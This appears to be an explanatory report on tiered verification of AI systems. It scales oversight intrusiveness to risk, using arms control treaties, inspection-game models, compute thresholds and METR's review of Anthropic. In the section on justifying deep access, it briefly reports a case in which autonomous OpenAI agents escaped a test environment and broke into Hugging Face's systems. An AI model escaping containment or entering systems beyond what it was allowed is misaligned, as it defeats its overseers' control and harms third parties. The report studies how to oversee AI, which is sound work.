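# Tiered verification for AI: matching the intrusiveness of oversight to risk

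## What verification is and how intrusive it can be

Under tiered verification, the most dangerous systems get the deepest inspection and the least dangerous get little or none. Most of the precedents come from arms control, and lawmakers and researchers now want to apply the idea to artificial intelligence. Inspections vary in depth because a light check takes little effort but may miss a dangerous system, while a deep check can take months and shows outsiders information the owner has reasons to keep private, some of which would do harm if it spread.

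In November 2026 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published a review of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic had invited the researchers in, shown them benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview staff. They concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An outsider would have struggled to see this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi pointed out that the public models alone are compatible with one jump and an otherwise steady pace, but that the internal models don't fit this pattern. The review occupied some of METR's staff for months, and Anthropic redacted a lot of the report, so the public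 can see only part of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

### Verification, monitoring, inspection and audit

Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule or telling the truth about its conduct. The standard definition comes from arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean confirming whether a particular claim,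 commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used. AI oversight needs both senses because the "rule" is often a company's own public promise.

Verification involves judging information, while monitoring only collects it. For example, a camera at the door of a data centre is a form of monitoring, and it becomes part of verification when someone compares the footage with the chip deliveries the owner declared and decides whether the two match. An inspection, which puts people on a site for a limited time, is usually one of several sources of evidence.

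An audit is broader than verifying claims. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. The standard matters because a company can accurately describe weak safeguards, and an auditor who only verified its statements would pass it.

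None of these activities produces certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. For arms control, UNIDIR and VERTIC propose that verification should have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to act on it. Incomplete checking can still deter cheating, because a cheater cannot know which violations will go unnoticed. Punishing violations is a separate task that even a good verification system cannot replace.

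### The parts of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how far oversight reaches into what the overseen party would otherwise keep private. It has several dimensions, and a designer can change one without changing the others.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) breaks verification down in this way for 31 arms control agreements. It scores each on the number of its mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, how automatic the triggers are, its provisions for satellites and other national means of surveillance, and how many phases of a weapon's life it covers. Number and depth get the most weight, but the weights are the researchers' own judgement, and their online tool lets users change them. The number of mechanisms is a doubtful guide to intrusiveness in particular, since a treaty can have many shallow ones. The list also omits how often inspectors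 come and how long they stay.

The most obvious way to vary how intrusive verification is is to change the depth of access. For AI, shallow access means what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, in which the tester puts questions to a model through an interface and sees only the answers. Deeper access can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides up its computing power, the minutes of its safety decisions, and its staff. The host can limit what inspectors see through what arms controllers call managed access. It may shroud equipment, switch off certain computers or open only some areas of a site, so that inspectors can check compliance without learning everything else.

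The choice of inspector also affects how much a given depth of access burdens the host, even if different inspectors would look at exactly the same things. A government might show an international agency something it would never show a rival, and some treaties let the host reject individual inspectors or whole nationalities.

Inspections can be frequent and long-lasting but only moderately deep. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. They stayed for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Despite its length, the Votkinsk inspection concentrated on what came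 out of the factory. AI probably needs frequent checks more than missiles did, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

A designer must also settle what triggers an inspection and whether the host can refuse it. Routine visits follow a schedule that the host knows in advance, while short-notice visits leave less time to hide anything. A party can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a violation. UNIDIR and VERTIC distinguish a "red light" rule, under which the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it, from a "green light" rule, under which it needs a vote in favour. The inspectors and their rights on site could be identical under both rules, but a suspected party with enough allies can avoid inspection under the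 green light rule. Some treaties deny the host any right to refuse. Even then, the host can delay the inspection over paperwork and travel, although other parties may read an outright refusal as an admission.

The last setting is the stage of a system's life at which oversight applies. An AI model goes through training, use inside the company, public release and later updates, much as a missile goes through production, deployment and destruction. A scheme that started at release would have missed the evidence METR found in Anthropic's unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

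These settings can partly substitute for one another and for technology. Many of the ideal technical tools for checking AI do not exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. A sensor may also replace a visit, though it may be more intrusive than the visit would have been.

### Four levels of oversight in arms control

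Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They used the same treaty database as the scoring exercise. A working group at Uppsala University in Sweden built the database and first released it in 2024, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The sorting came out of a two-day research sprint, so the categories are best taken as a useful first attempt.

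Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight at all, the lowest level. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, was one of these until 1980, when the UN General Assembly in effect began to give it an oversight mechanism.

The next level is consultation. Parties may raise concerns and must discuss them, but no one has to disclose information or open sites to inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that states suspecting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention consult one another and have no formal inspection process to use.

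At the level of demonstrated compliance, or self-reporting, a party reports on its own conduct and nobody checks the report. For example, members of the Landmine Convention send the UN Secretary-General a yearly report on their compliance.

Verified compliance is the top level, where someone other than the overseen party has access rights and uses them to check compliance. One example is the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose inspection protocol ran to 74 pages (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

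Actual treaties don't fit neatly into these levels. The Landmine Convention also provides for fact-finding missions, which go beyond self-reporting. The higher levels also tend to include the lower ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how, in the more demanding nuclear treaties, each side first declared the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other side then checked the declaration by satellite and on the ground.

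SALT I, the American–Soviet missile agreement of 1972, fits worst of all. Mayhew and colleagues record that the two sides verified it only through national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without entering the other's territory), with a consultative body for disputes. Yet each side was plainly checking the other, and Wan, Tefera and colleagues list the SALT talks among the achievements of the great age of verification. That choice is defensible, because a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites is a limited form of access. But it puts SALT I in the same category as START I, which had 74 pages of inspection rules, so the level of an agreement is a poor measure of its intrusiveness.

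A level also differs from a tier, which is a class of systems or facilities that face the same oversight duties. A tiered scheme could use several levels, with self-reporting for most systems and inspection for a few.

### Who checks, and how deeply

The parties to a treaty can verify each other's compliance, though people often take "verified" to mean "verified by a third party." Under the INF and START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected each other. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan and colleagues, describes verified compliance as access for an independent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compares it to a teacher checking homework, yet it counts both treaties as examples.

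That arrangement is party-to-party inspection. Third-party verification requires a checker that is neither the overseen party nor its rival or customer, such as an international agency or an independent auditor. Party-to-party inspection has historically been much more common. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verified-compliance mechanisms in arms control agreements and found that the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and 53 percent of the multilateral ones, or roughly four in five overall.

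According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a third party mostly adds scale and credibility. Two states can arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred states can hardly organise all the mutual visits, and a rival's accusations are easier to dismiss as politics than a neutral secretariat's findings. A third party does not necessarily add depth. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tended to get access to broader areas, while parties inspecting each other examined particular items in more depth. Because the treaties concern different weapons, this doesn't prove that rivals look harder, but it is evidence against assuming that an independent inspector sees more.

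AI already has plenty of oversight that is independent but shallow. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments of AI systems rely on public information and public products. Someone who reads that a model has passed "independent testing" therefore doesn't know what the testers were allowed to see. Assuming that independent testing is thorough is a mistake, but in diplomacy it may do more harm to assume that verification requires a neutral agency. Negotiators who believe this could put off any checking until such an agency exists, although the two Cold War rivals checked each other without one.

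### Companies under law and states under agreement

AI can be verified in two different settings. In one, a government oversees companies under its own law. An early example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law requires developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends protection to whistleblowers. This is mostly self-reporting. A company may lobby against such a law or challenge it in court, but it has to comply while the law stands.

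In the other setting, states check one another under an agreement, and nobody has the authority to compel a rival. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* says the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on its verifiability, the extent to which states can tell whether others are complying. A state that wants to inspect a rival's facilities must normally open its own, so it can demand only as much access as it is willing to give. A regulator faces no such bargain with the companies it oversees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the agreements reached in the early 1970s relied on national technical means. These include satellites, which don't need the other state's permission but can observe only what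 is visible from orbit.

Some AI treaty proposals combine the two kinds of checker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each run a verification effort built on their own intelligence agencies, alongside a joint technical body.

Domestic and international verification overlap in practice. Companies own most frontier AI, so treaty inspectors would often work in private data centres, and the host government would need domestic legal powers to let them in. Concern about company secrets can also derail an agreement between states. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Many of the same techniques work in both settings. Scher and Thiergart write mainly about verification between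 states, but say their methods could also serve domestic regulation.

No law or treaty required METR's review of Anthropic, so it belongs to neither setting. Brundage and colleagues note that developers generally join outside evaluations voluntarily and keep much of the control over the terms. In that respect, a company today resembles a sovereign state, which also admits inspectors by consent.

Oversight duties usually fall first on frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Laws more often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for risk. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training on the same model,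 according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The state has a separate class for large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10^25, to identify models that pose "systemic risks", Epoch AI notes.

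*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. But the correlation is loose, and Brundage and colleagues think it is dangerous to base a rule on the initial phase of training alone. Later reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and the computing power a model uses while it runs now account for more of its capabilities.

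## Whether oversight should grow with risk

Compute thresholds make sense only if riskier systems should face closer oversight than the rest. The most practical reason for closer oversight of riskier systems is that inspectors are scarce. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partner agencies visit fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). AI has far fewer sites to visit, but it also has few qualified inspectors. Brundage and colleagues say that training more of them without lowering standards is one of the field's most urgent problems.

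Inspection also burdens the inspected party. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even a tester who can only put questions to a model can sometimes extract its training data or use the answers to build an imitation. Deeper access exposes more, and a long review can delay a release. The burden is greatest for small developers, because a review that occupies ten employees for a month could halt a company of fifteen but would only inconvenience a company of thousands.

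These costs are easier to justify for some systems than for others. Regulators usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of the possible harm by its probability (Black and Baldwin, 2012, *When risk-based regulation aims low*). Many people might die if inspectors miss a violation involving a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but a missed violation involving a film recommender would do little harm.

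Supporters of tiering also expect companies and states to accept proportionate demands more readily. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan and colleagues judge deep access to AI systems much harder to justify than reporting duties, which suggests that a designer should ask for it sparingly. Companies resist it even after serious incidents. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They report that the only outside investigators got six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Tiering gives fewer parties a reason to object, but those that still have one are the largest companies, which can spend the most on opposing it.

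### Treating every system alike

A designer could avoid sorting AI systems by risk and give them all the same duties. The cheapest way is to keep those duties light, such as a yearly report. The rule is easy to understand, and nobody can escape it by changing category. But a developer willing to break the rules on a dangerous system would probably also be willing to file a false report, and nobody would check it.

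Imposing heavy duties on every AI system would catch much more, but it would be expensive. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) illustrates the problem with ticket inspectors. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. If the city had only one inspector, many passengers would ride free, but if it had enough to check everyone, all passengers would pay and its large staff would never collect a fine. In Avenhaus's model, the best rate of checking equals the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty, because the expected fine then equals the fare and dodging saves nothing. Inspecting every AI system deeply would be even less worthwhile than checking every passenger, because a deep inspection of a harmless model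 puts secrets at risk as well as wasting staff time.

Targeted inspection has done better than random inspection where researchers could compare the two, although random inspection needs no estimate of risk and isn't open to lobbying. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, studied an Indian pollution regulator that visited half of its plants less than once a year and the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. They estimated that the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used an OSHA programme that picked some workplaces at random. An inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over the next five years, and they estimated that better targeting could have prevented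 up to twice as many injuries as the programme did. Both comparisons rely on statistical models, since nobody ran the policies side by side.

Randomness is still valuable for timing. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run once every six days on a schedule that local governments know. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite readings and found significantly dirtier air on days when the monitors were off. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing which systems to inspect according to risk and the dates at random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a few visits over many periods while the host counts them. If the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, the host does best to comply as long as any visits remain. A fixed yearly quota therefore stops deterring violations after the last visit, unless the host can't tell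 that it was the last.

### How much inspection deters a violation

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s and also covers accounting and environmental surveillance. The simplest inspection game gives a condition for deterrence.

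Suppose that a party gains *b* from a violation that nobody detects, loses *F* if the inspector catches it, and gets zero from complying. Let *p* be the chance that the inspector catches it. On average, violating the rule then brings

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *F*.

Complying is the better choice when this amount is below zero. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *F*).

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a state deciding whether to break an arms control treaty. If the state would gain 10 from an undetected violation and lose 40 from a detected one, the inspector needs a chance of detection above 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, to deter it.

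The chance of catching a violation in any period is the frequency of inspection multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds the violation. A violator who faces exactly a 20 percent chance of being caught is indifferent, so deterrence requires slightly more than that. A shallow check that finds the violation 25 percent of the time must therefore take place in just over 80 percent of periods (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), while a deep inspection that finds it 80 percent of the time needs to take place in just over 25 percent. Because depth can substitute for frequency, a designer can offer a host the choice between frequent light visits and occasional deep ones.

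Checking more often can't always make up for checking less deeply. A single check that finds the violation only 15 percent of the time can't deter it even if inspectors run the check every period. If the penalty *F* falls from 40 to 10, the required chance of detection rises to 0.5, which the 25 percent check can't reach at any frequency. A government can write a large *F* into law by fining companies, but a state that catches a rival cheating has to retaliate or leave the agreement, and the rival may doubt that it will do either. Shallow checks may therefore not be enough where penalties are weak.

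Repeating a check, within one period or over several, can raise the chance of eventually detecting a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognizes a faulty control 80 percent of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 68.6 percent over three, assuming the audits are independent and each has the same chance of success. If the auditor's access can't reveal the fault, repeating the audit with the same access won't find it.

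Goyal and colleagues tested how far other resources can replace access to a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. Both experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers. In a third experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, access to a first hidden layer helped most and access to further layers added little. More queries are not the same as more visits, but the results suggest that light, frequent checks will work better against honest mistakes than against a company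 that falsifies evidence.

False alarms also raise the amount of inspection needed, because they make compliance less attractive. If a compliant party has a 10 percent chance of a false accusation that brings a loss of 10, its average loss from complying is 1, and the required chance of detection in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.22. Avenhaus also shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy in advance can restore compliance in a model where false alarms would otherwise undermine it. This modestly supports publishing the duties of each tier.

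The condition doesn't include harm to other people. Avenhaus's model does include the inspector's own losses from a violation, but they drop out of the calculation because a violator weighs only its own gain and loss. Two systems with the same *b* and *F* need the same inspection even if one could kill thousands and the other could only misprice airline tickets. The formula supports scaling inspection with temptation, and Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort into the classes of site where violations pay more. Temptation and danger may often go together in AI, since the most capable models are also the most profitable, but they don't have to. If a law set fines in proportion to harm, the formula would even lead to fewer inspections for the most dangerous systems. That would be reckless, because a developer may misjudge its own model without meaning to break any rule, and no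 fine can undo a catastrophe.

### Dividing a limited budget

The potential harm of a violation matters when a regulator decides where to send its inspectors. As an illustration, suppose a regulator oversees 100 systems, each with a 10 percent chance of a violation in a given year. A violation would do 1,000 units of harm in 5 of the systems and 10 units in the other 95, so the expected harm without inspection is 595 units. The regulator has 100 inspector-weeks. A deep inspection takes five inspector-weeks and finds a violation 80 percent of the time, while a shallow check takes one and finds it 25 percent of the time. Finding a violation prevents the harm.

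| Scheme | Inspector-weeks | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Deep inspection of 20 systems chosen at random | 100 | 95 |
| Shallow check of all 100 systems | 100 | 149 |
| Deep inspection of the 5 dangerous systems, shallow checks of 75 minor ones | 100 | 419 |
| Deep inspection of all 100 systems | 500 | 476 |

The tiered scheme prevents 88 percent as much harm as deep inspection of everything, with a fifth of the effort. This advantage depends on the hundredfold difference in harm. If every system could do the same damage, the best use of the 100 weeks would be to check all of them shallowly, because shallow checks find more violations per week than deep inspections in this example.

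The illustration also treats violations as accidents that happen at a fixed rate, but real violators pay attention to where inspectors go. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who can audit only one of several targets and an attacker who takes this into account when choosing a target. Against such an opponent, leaving the minor systems unchecked would invite violations there, so the light tier should keep some inspections even when it would seem better to use them all on the dangerous systems.

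### Objections to tiering

Tiering requires someone to estimate a system's risk before inspecting it, and such estimates can be poor. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) reports that when OSHA targeted workplaces by injury rate alone, inspectors visited many fully compliant firms. They missed others whose rates looked low because the firms reported inaccurately or because their hazards hadn't yet caused grave harm. A dangerous AI system could easily have a clean record for the same reasons.

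Poor information can be much better than none. Duflo and colleagues found that the Indian regulator knew little about how much its plants polluted, yet its targeting far outperformed random choice. In the illustration above, if the regulator misclassifies one of the five dangerous systems as minor and one minor system as dangerous, the harm prevented falls from 419 units to about 359, still more than twice what uniform shallow checks achieve. But AI systems may be harder to sort by risk than factories, and a regulator that misclassified all five dangerous systems would prevent less harm than one that checked every system equally.

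A regulator can also use random inspections to find out where its estimates are wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, almost line by line, and uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to train the model that picks suspicious returns for other audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested selection methods on these data. Methods that selected only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment produced substantially distorted estimates for taxpayers as a whole, and even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the distortion. However, random selection puts some honest taxpayers through a demanding audit. There are too few frontier developers for random sampling to be much use with them, but it could work among the many smaller systems, where a regulator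 would most want to find those whose risk it had underestimated.

Firms can avoid stricter oversight by staying just below the threshold that triggers it. Spain has a special tax unit that monitors firms with more than €6 million in reported revenue, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms clustered just below that line. An earlier version of the study, *Heterogeneous responses to effective tax enforcement*, estimated that these firms cut their reported revenue by an average of €101,000, or 1.7 percent. An AI developer could likewise keep a model just under a compute threshold. Evasion this small is tolerable, because a system slightly below a sensible threshold should be only slightly less risky than one just above it. It would matter more if developers could hide a far larger system in the light tier, which is another reason to inspect a few of the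 systems there without warning.

Systems can also become dangerous after a regulator has stopped paying attention. Black and Baldwin distinguish sites that could never do much harm from sites that are low-risk only because their managers run them well. Those managers may grow complacent, especially if inspectors stop coming. But Black and Baldwin also cite evidence that longer gaps between inspections have little or no effect on how quickly compliance decays. If that holds for AI, the light tier needs only occasional inspections and some way to notice change, such as a duty to report it.

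A tier records how closely inspectors examine a product, not what they find, but customers may assume that a product examined so closely must be safe. The label "low risk" misleads too. Black and Baldwin write that in practice regulators use it to mean "low priority", and a regulator may call only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to handle. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, their level of assurance and the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. This should help insurers and other careful readers more than customers who see only an advertisement that a product passed the government's toughest inspection.

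Many low-risk systems may together do more harm than one high-risk system. Black and Baldwin give the example of thousands of farms that each release a little effluent into the same water. No single farm justifies much of an inspector's time, but the combined pollution is serious, and a regulator that scores risks farm by farm will miss it. Even so, a larger combined harm doesn't justify moving inspectors from dangerous systems to minor ones. If the illustration had 10,000 minor systems instead of 95, their expected harm would be 10,000 units, twenty times that of the five dangerous ones. But a week of deep inspection on a dangerous system would still prevent 16 units of harm, while a week of shallow checks on minor ones would prevent a quarter of a unit.

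Cheaper tools suit minor systems better. Environmental regulators use registration and general rules for minor sites. Ireland's regulator relies heavily on operators to assess themselves, while the regulator for England and Wales introduced third-party audits for farms. Black and Baldwin also mention meat from one contaminated source that ends up in thousands of products. Similarly, thousands of companies may build products on a single flawed AI model, and inspecting the model's developer rather than those companies is the efficient way to address the flaw.

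Some critics would put the effort into resilience, which RAND (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends as the main goal of AI policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks and argue that resilience, which they call the most neglected of these, must become central. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives reasons to doubt that controlling a few developers would be enough. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for longer, governments would need increasingly demanding controls, including restrictions on models that anyone can download.

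This is a better argument against prolonged restrictions than against inspection. The same essay accepts that evaluating models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare. If nobody outside the developer knows what a new model can do, software companies can't patch the weaknesses it will exploit, and health agencies can't stock the right supplies. It's also unclear whether inspection and preparation compete for the same resources. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience, though the more than 50 experts ITPro asked didn't agree on what the term means. Inspection mostly needs skilled people and either a company's permission or a legal right of entry. But if rivals do catch up within months, deep inspection is most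 useful before a model's release and much less useful once anyone can download an equivalent.

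## Whether arms control treaties match verification to danger

States have negotiated arms control for two centuries, so their treaties should show whether they reserve the most intrusive inspections for the most dangerous weapons. The studies of the Uppsala treaty database come from a research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University's nuclear disarmament institute, held online in April 2026. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students took part, in more than 20 teams according to the Centre's *AMC Data*. One team found that more dangerous weapons had stronger verification on average, but the exceptions were so large that a weapon's danger is a poor guide to the verification in any one treaty.

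### The Composite Verification Intensity Score

The Composite Verification Intensity Score in *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan and colleagues, runs from 0 to 100. Of its six variables, the number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic triggers and coverage of the weapon's life cycle each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights because the team thinks they support verification without directly verifying anything. The article does not give these two weights.

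High-risk treaties scored 13.97 points more on average than low-risk ones. The scores of individual agreements differ by much more than that.

| Agreement | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START (2010) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
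| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Nuclear missiles and engineered germs could both kill millions, but START I scores almost 40 points higher than the Biological Weapons Convention. That difference is nearly three times the gap between the averages. Open Skies limits no weapons, yet it scores above the average high-risk treaty.

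The article doesn't explain how the team decided which treaties were high-risk, how many fell into each group, or whether a gap of this size could arise by chance. With so few cases, a handful of treaties could account for much of the gap. START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, average 56 points. If the high-risk group contained 15 treaties averaging 34 points, for example, removing those three would lower its average to about 28 and shrink the gap from 14 points to about 8.

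The choice of agreements may also distort the gap. The team scored 31 of the 128 agreements in the database, probably those with at least one mechanism for verified compliance, since Chennery and colleagues also count 31 of these. If so, the score leaves out the agreements in which states chose not to verify, including the nearly 40 percent with no oversight. Adding them would widen the gap if they mostly concern minor weapons, and narrow it if they mostly concern dangerous ones.

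The researchers report the same mixed results when they weight all six variables equally, so the choice of weights is a smaller problem than it may seem.

### Danger and political symmetry

Wan and colleagues think that political symmetry explains strong verification better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arsenals, so they had equal reason to demand rigorous checks and equal ability to insist on them. Wan and colleagues argue that agreements among many states have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this account, since major powers blocked a protocol in 2001 that would have added verification. The view that politics matters is common among specialists, including Mayhew and colleagues, who describe verification as a product of international and domestic politics as well as of technique.

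The Iran deal is a poor example of an agreement that symmetry made possible, although the team lists it as one. Iran let international inspectors into its nuclear sites in return for sanctions relief, while the United States and the other powers opened nothing comparable. Its score of 48.82 suggests that a large enough reward can produce deep verification between very unequal parties.

The evidence that a large membership weakens verification is also mixed. An undergraduate thesis by Moheb tested whether the number of parties to an agreement affects the number of verification methods and got contradictory results. The score slightly favours bilateral treaties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment from them, all in bilateral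 treaties, so no multilateral treaty could earn points for such clauses. Multilateral treaties can make up some of the difference by using independent inspectors, and both variables have low weights, so this bias can't explain a 40-point lead.

A more basic problem is that the most symmetrical pair of states also owned the most dangerous weapons. Separating the two explanations would require many agreements between equal rivals over minor weapons and many between unequal parties over very dangerous ones, and thirty-one agreements are too few for that. Symmetry is a reasonable interpretation of the outliers, but the team didn't measure it or test it against the alternatives.

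If this interpretation is right, the treaty record is not an argument against tiering AI oversight under domestic law, because a regulator does not need reciprocal terms with the companies it oversees. But when states negotiate with one another, their relationship may limit what verification is possible long before anyone has assessed how dangerous a system is.

### Treaty texts and actual inspections

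The Antarctic Treaty's low score of 17.35 is hard to reconcile with the treaty's inspection rights. Article VII lets the states that take part in the treaty's decisions appoint observers, who may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. They may inspect every station and installation, and any ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. Wan and colleagues attribute low scores like this one to the lack of a verification protocol or to a focus on prevention. But the Antarctic Treaty needed no separate protocol, because its inspection rights are in the main text.

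The published weights are enough to check the score. The two missing weights are each below 1.5, so all six must add up to less than 10. If the score is a weighted average, full marks for depth of access alone would earn more than 20 points, and full marks for automatic triggers would earn another 15 or more. A treaty with free access at any time should therefore score at least 35, about as many points as Open Skies. The team must have marked the treaty down on depth, and probably on triggers as well. Perhaps the scoring method gives more credit to a long list of specific provisions, like START I's, than to one broad clause.

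With a corrected score, the Antarctic Treaty would also be hard to reconcile with the expectation that inspectors get more access where the danger is greater. States granted one of the broadest inspection rights in arms control over a continent with almost no weapons, and they could accept such broad access because they had few secrets there.

The text of the nuclear treaties overstates what inspectors did. Under the INF Treaty, the right to on-site inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), while satellite surveillance continued. The treaty lasted until 2019. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, it had been without the right to send inspectors for 13 years. A single score of 53.74 covers the years with and without Americans watching the factory gate at Votkinsk.

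New START has the same problem. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty went without them for nearly six of its 15 years in force. Its score of 56.84 describes what the two governments agreed in 2010. That is useful for drafting a treaty, but a designer needs inspection records to know how much checking a treaty delivers. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to this by reviewing how verification worked in practice under three types of nuclear agreement.

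### Who carries out the inspections

The parties themselves carry out most verification mechanisms, including 95 percent of those in bilateral agreements. In multilateral agreements, bodies created by the treaty carry out 26 percent of the mechanisms and existing outside organisations carry out 21 percent.

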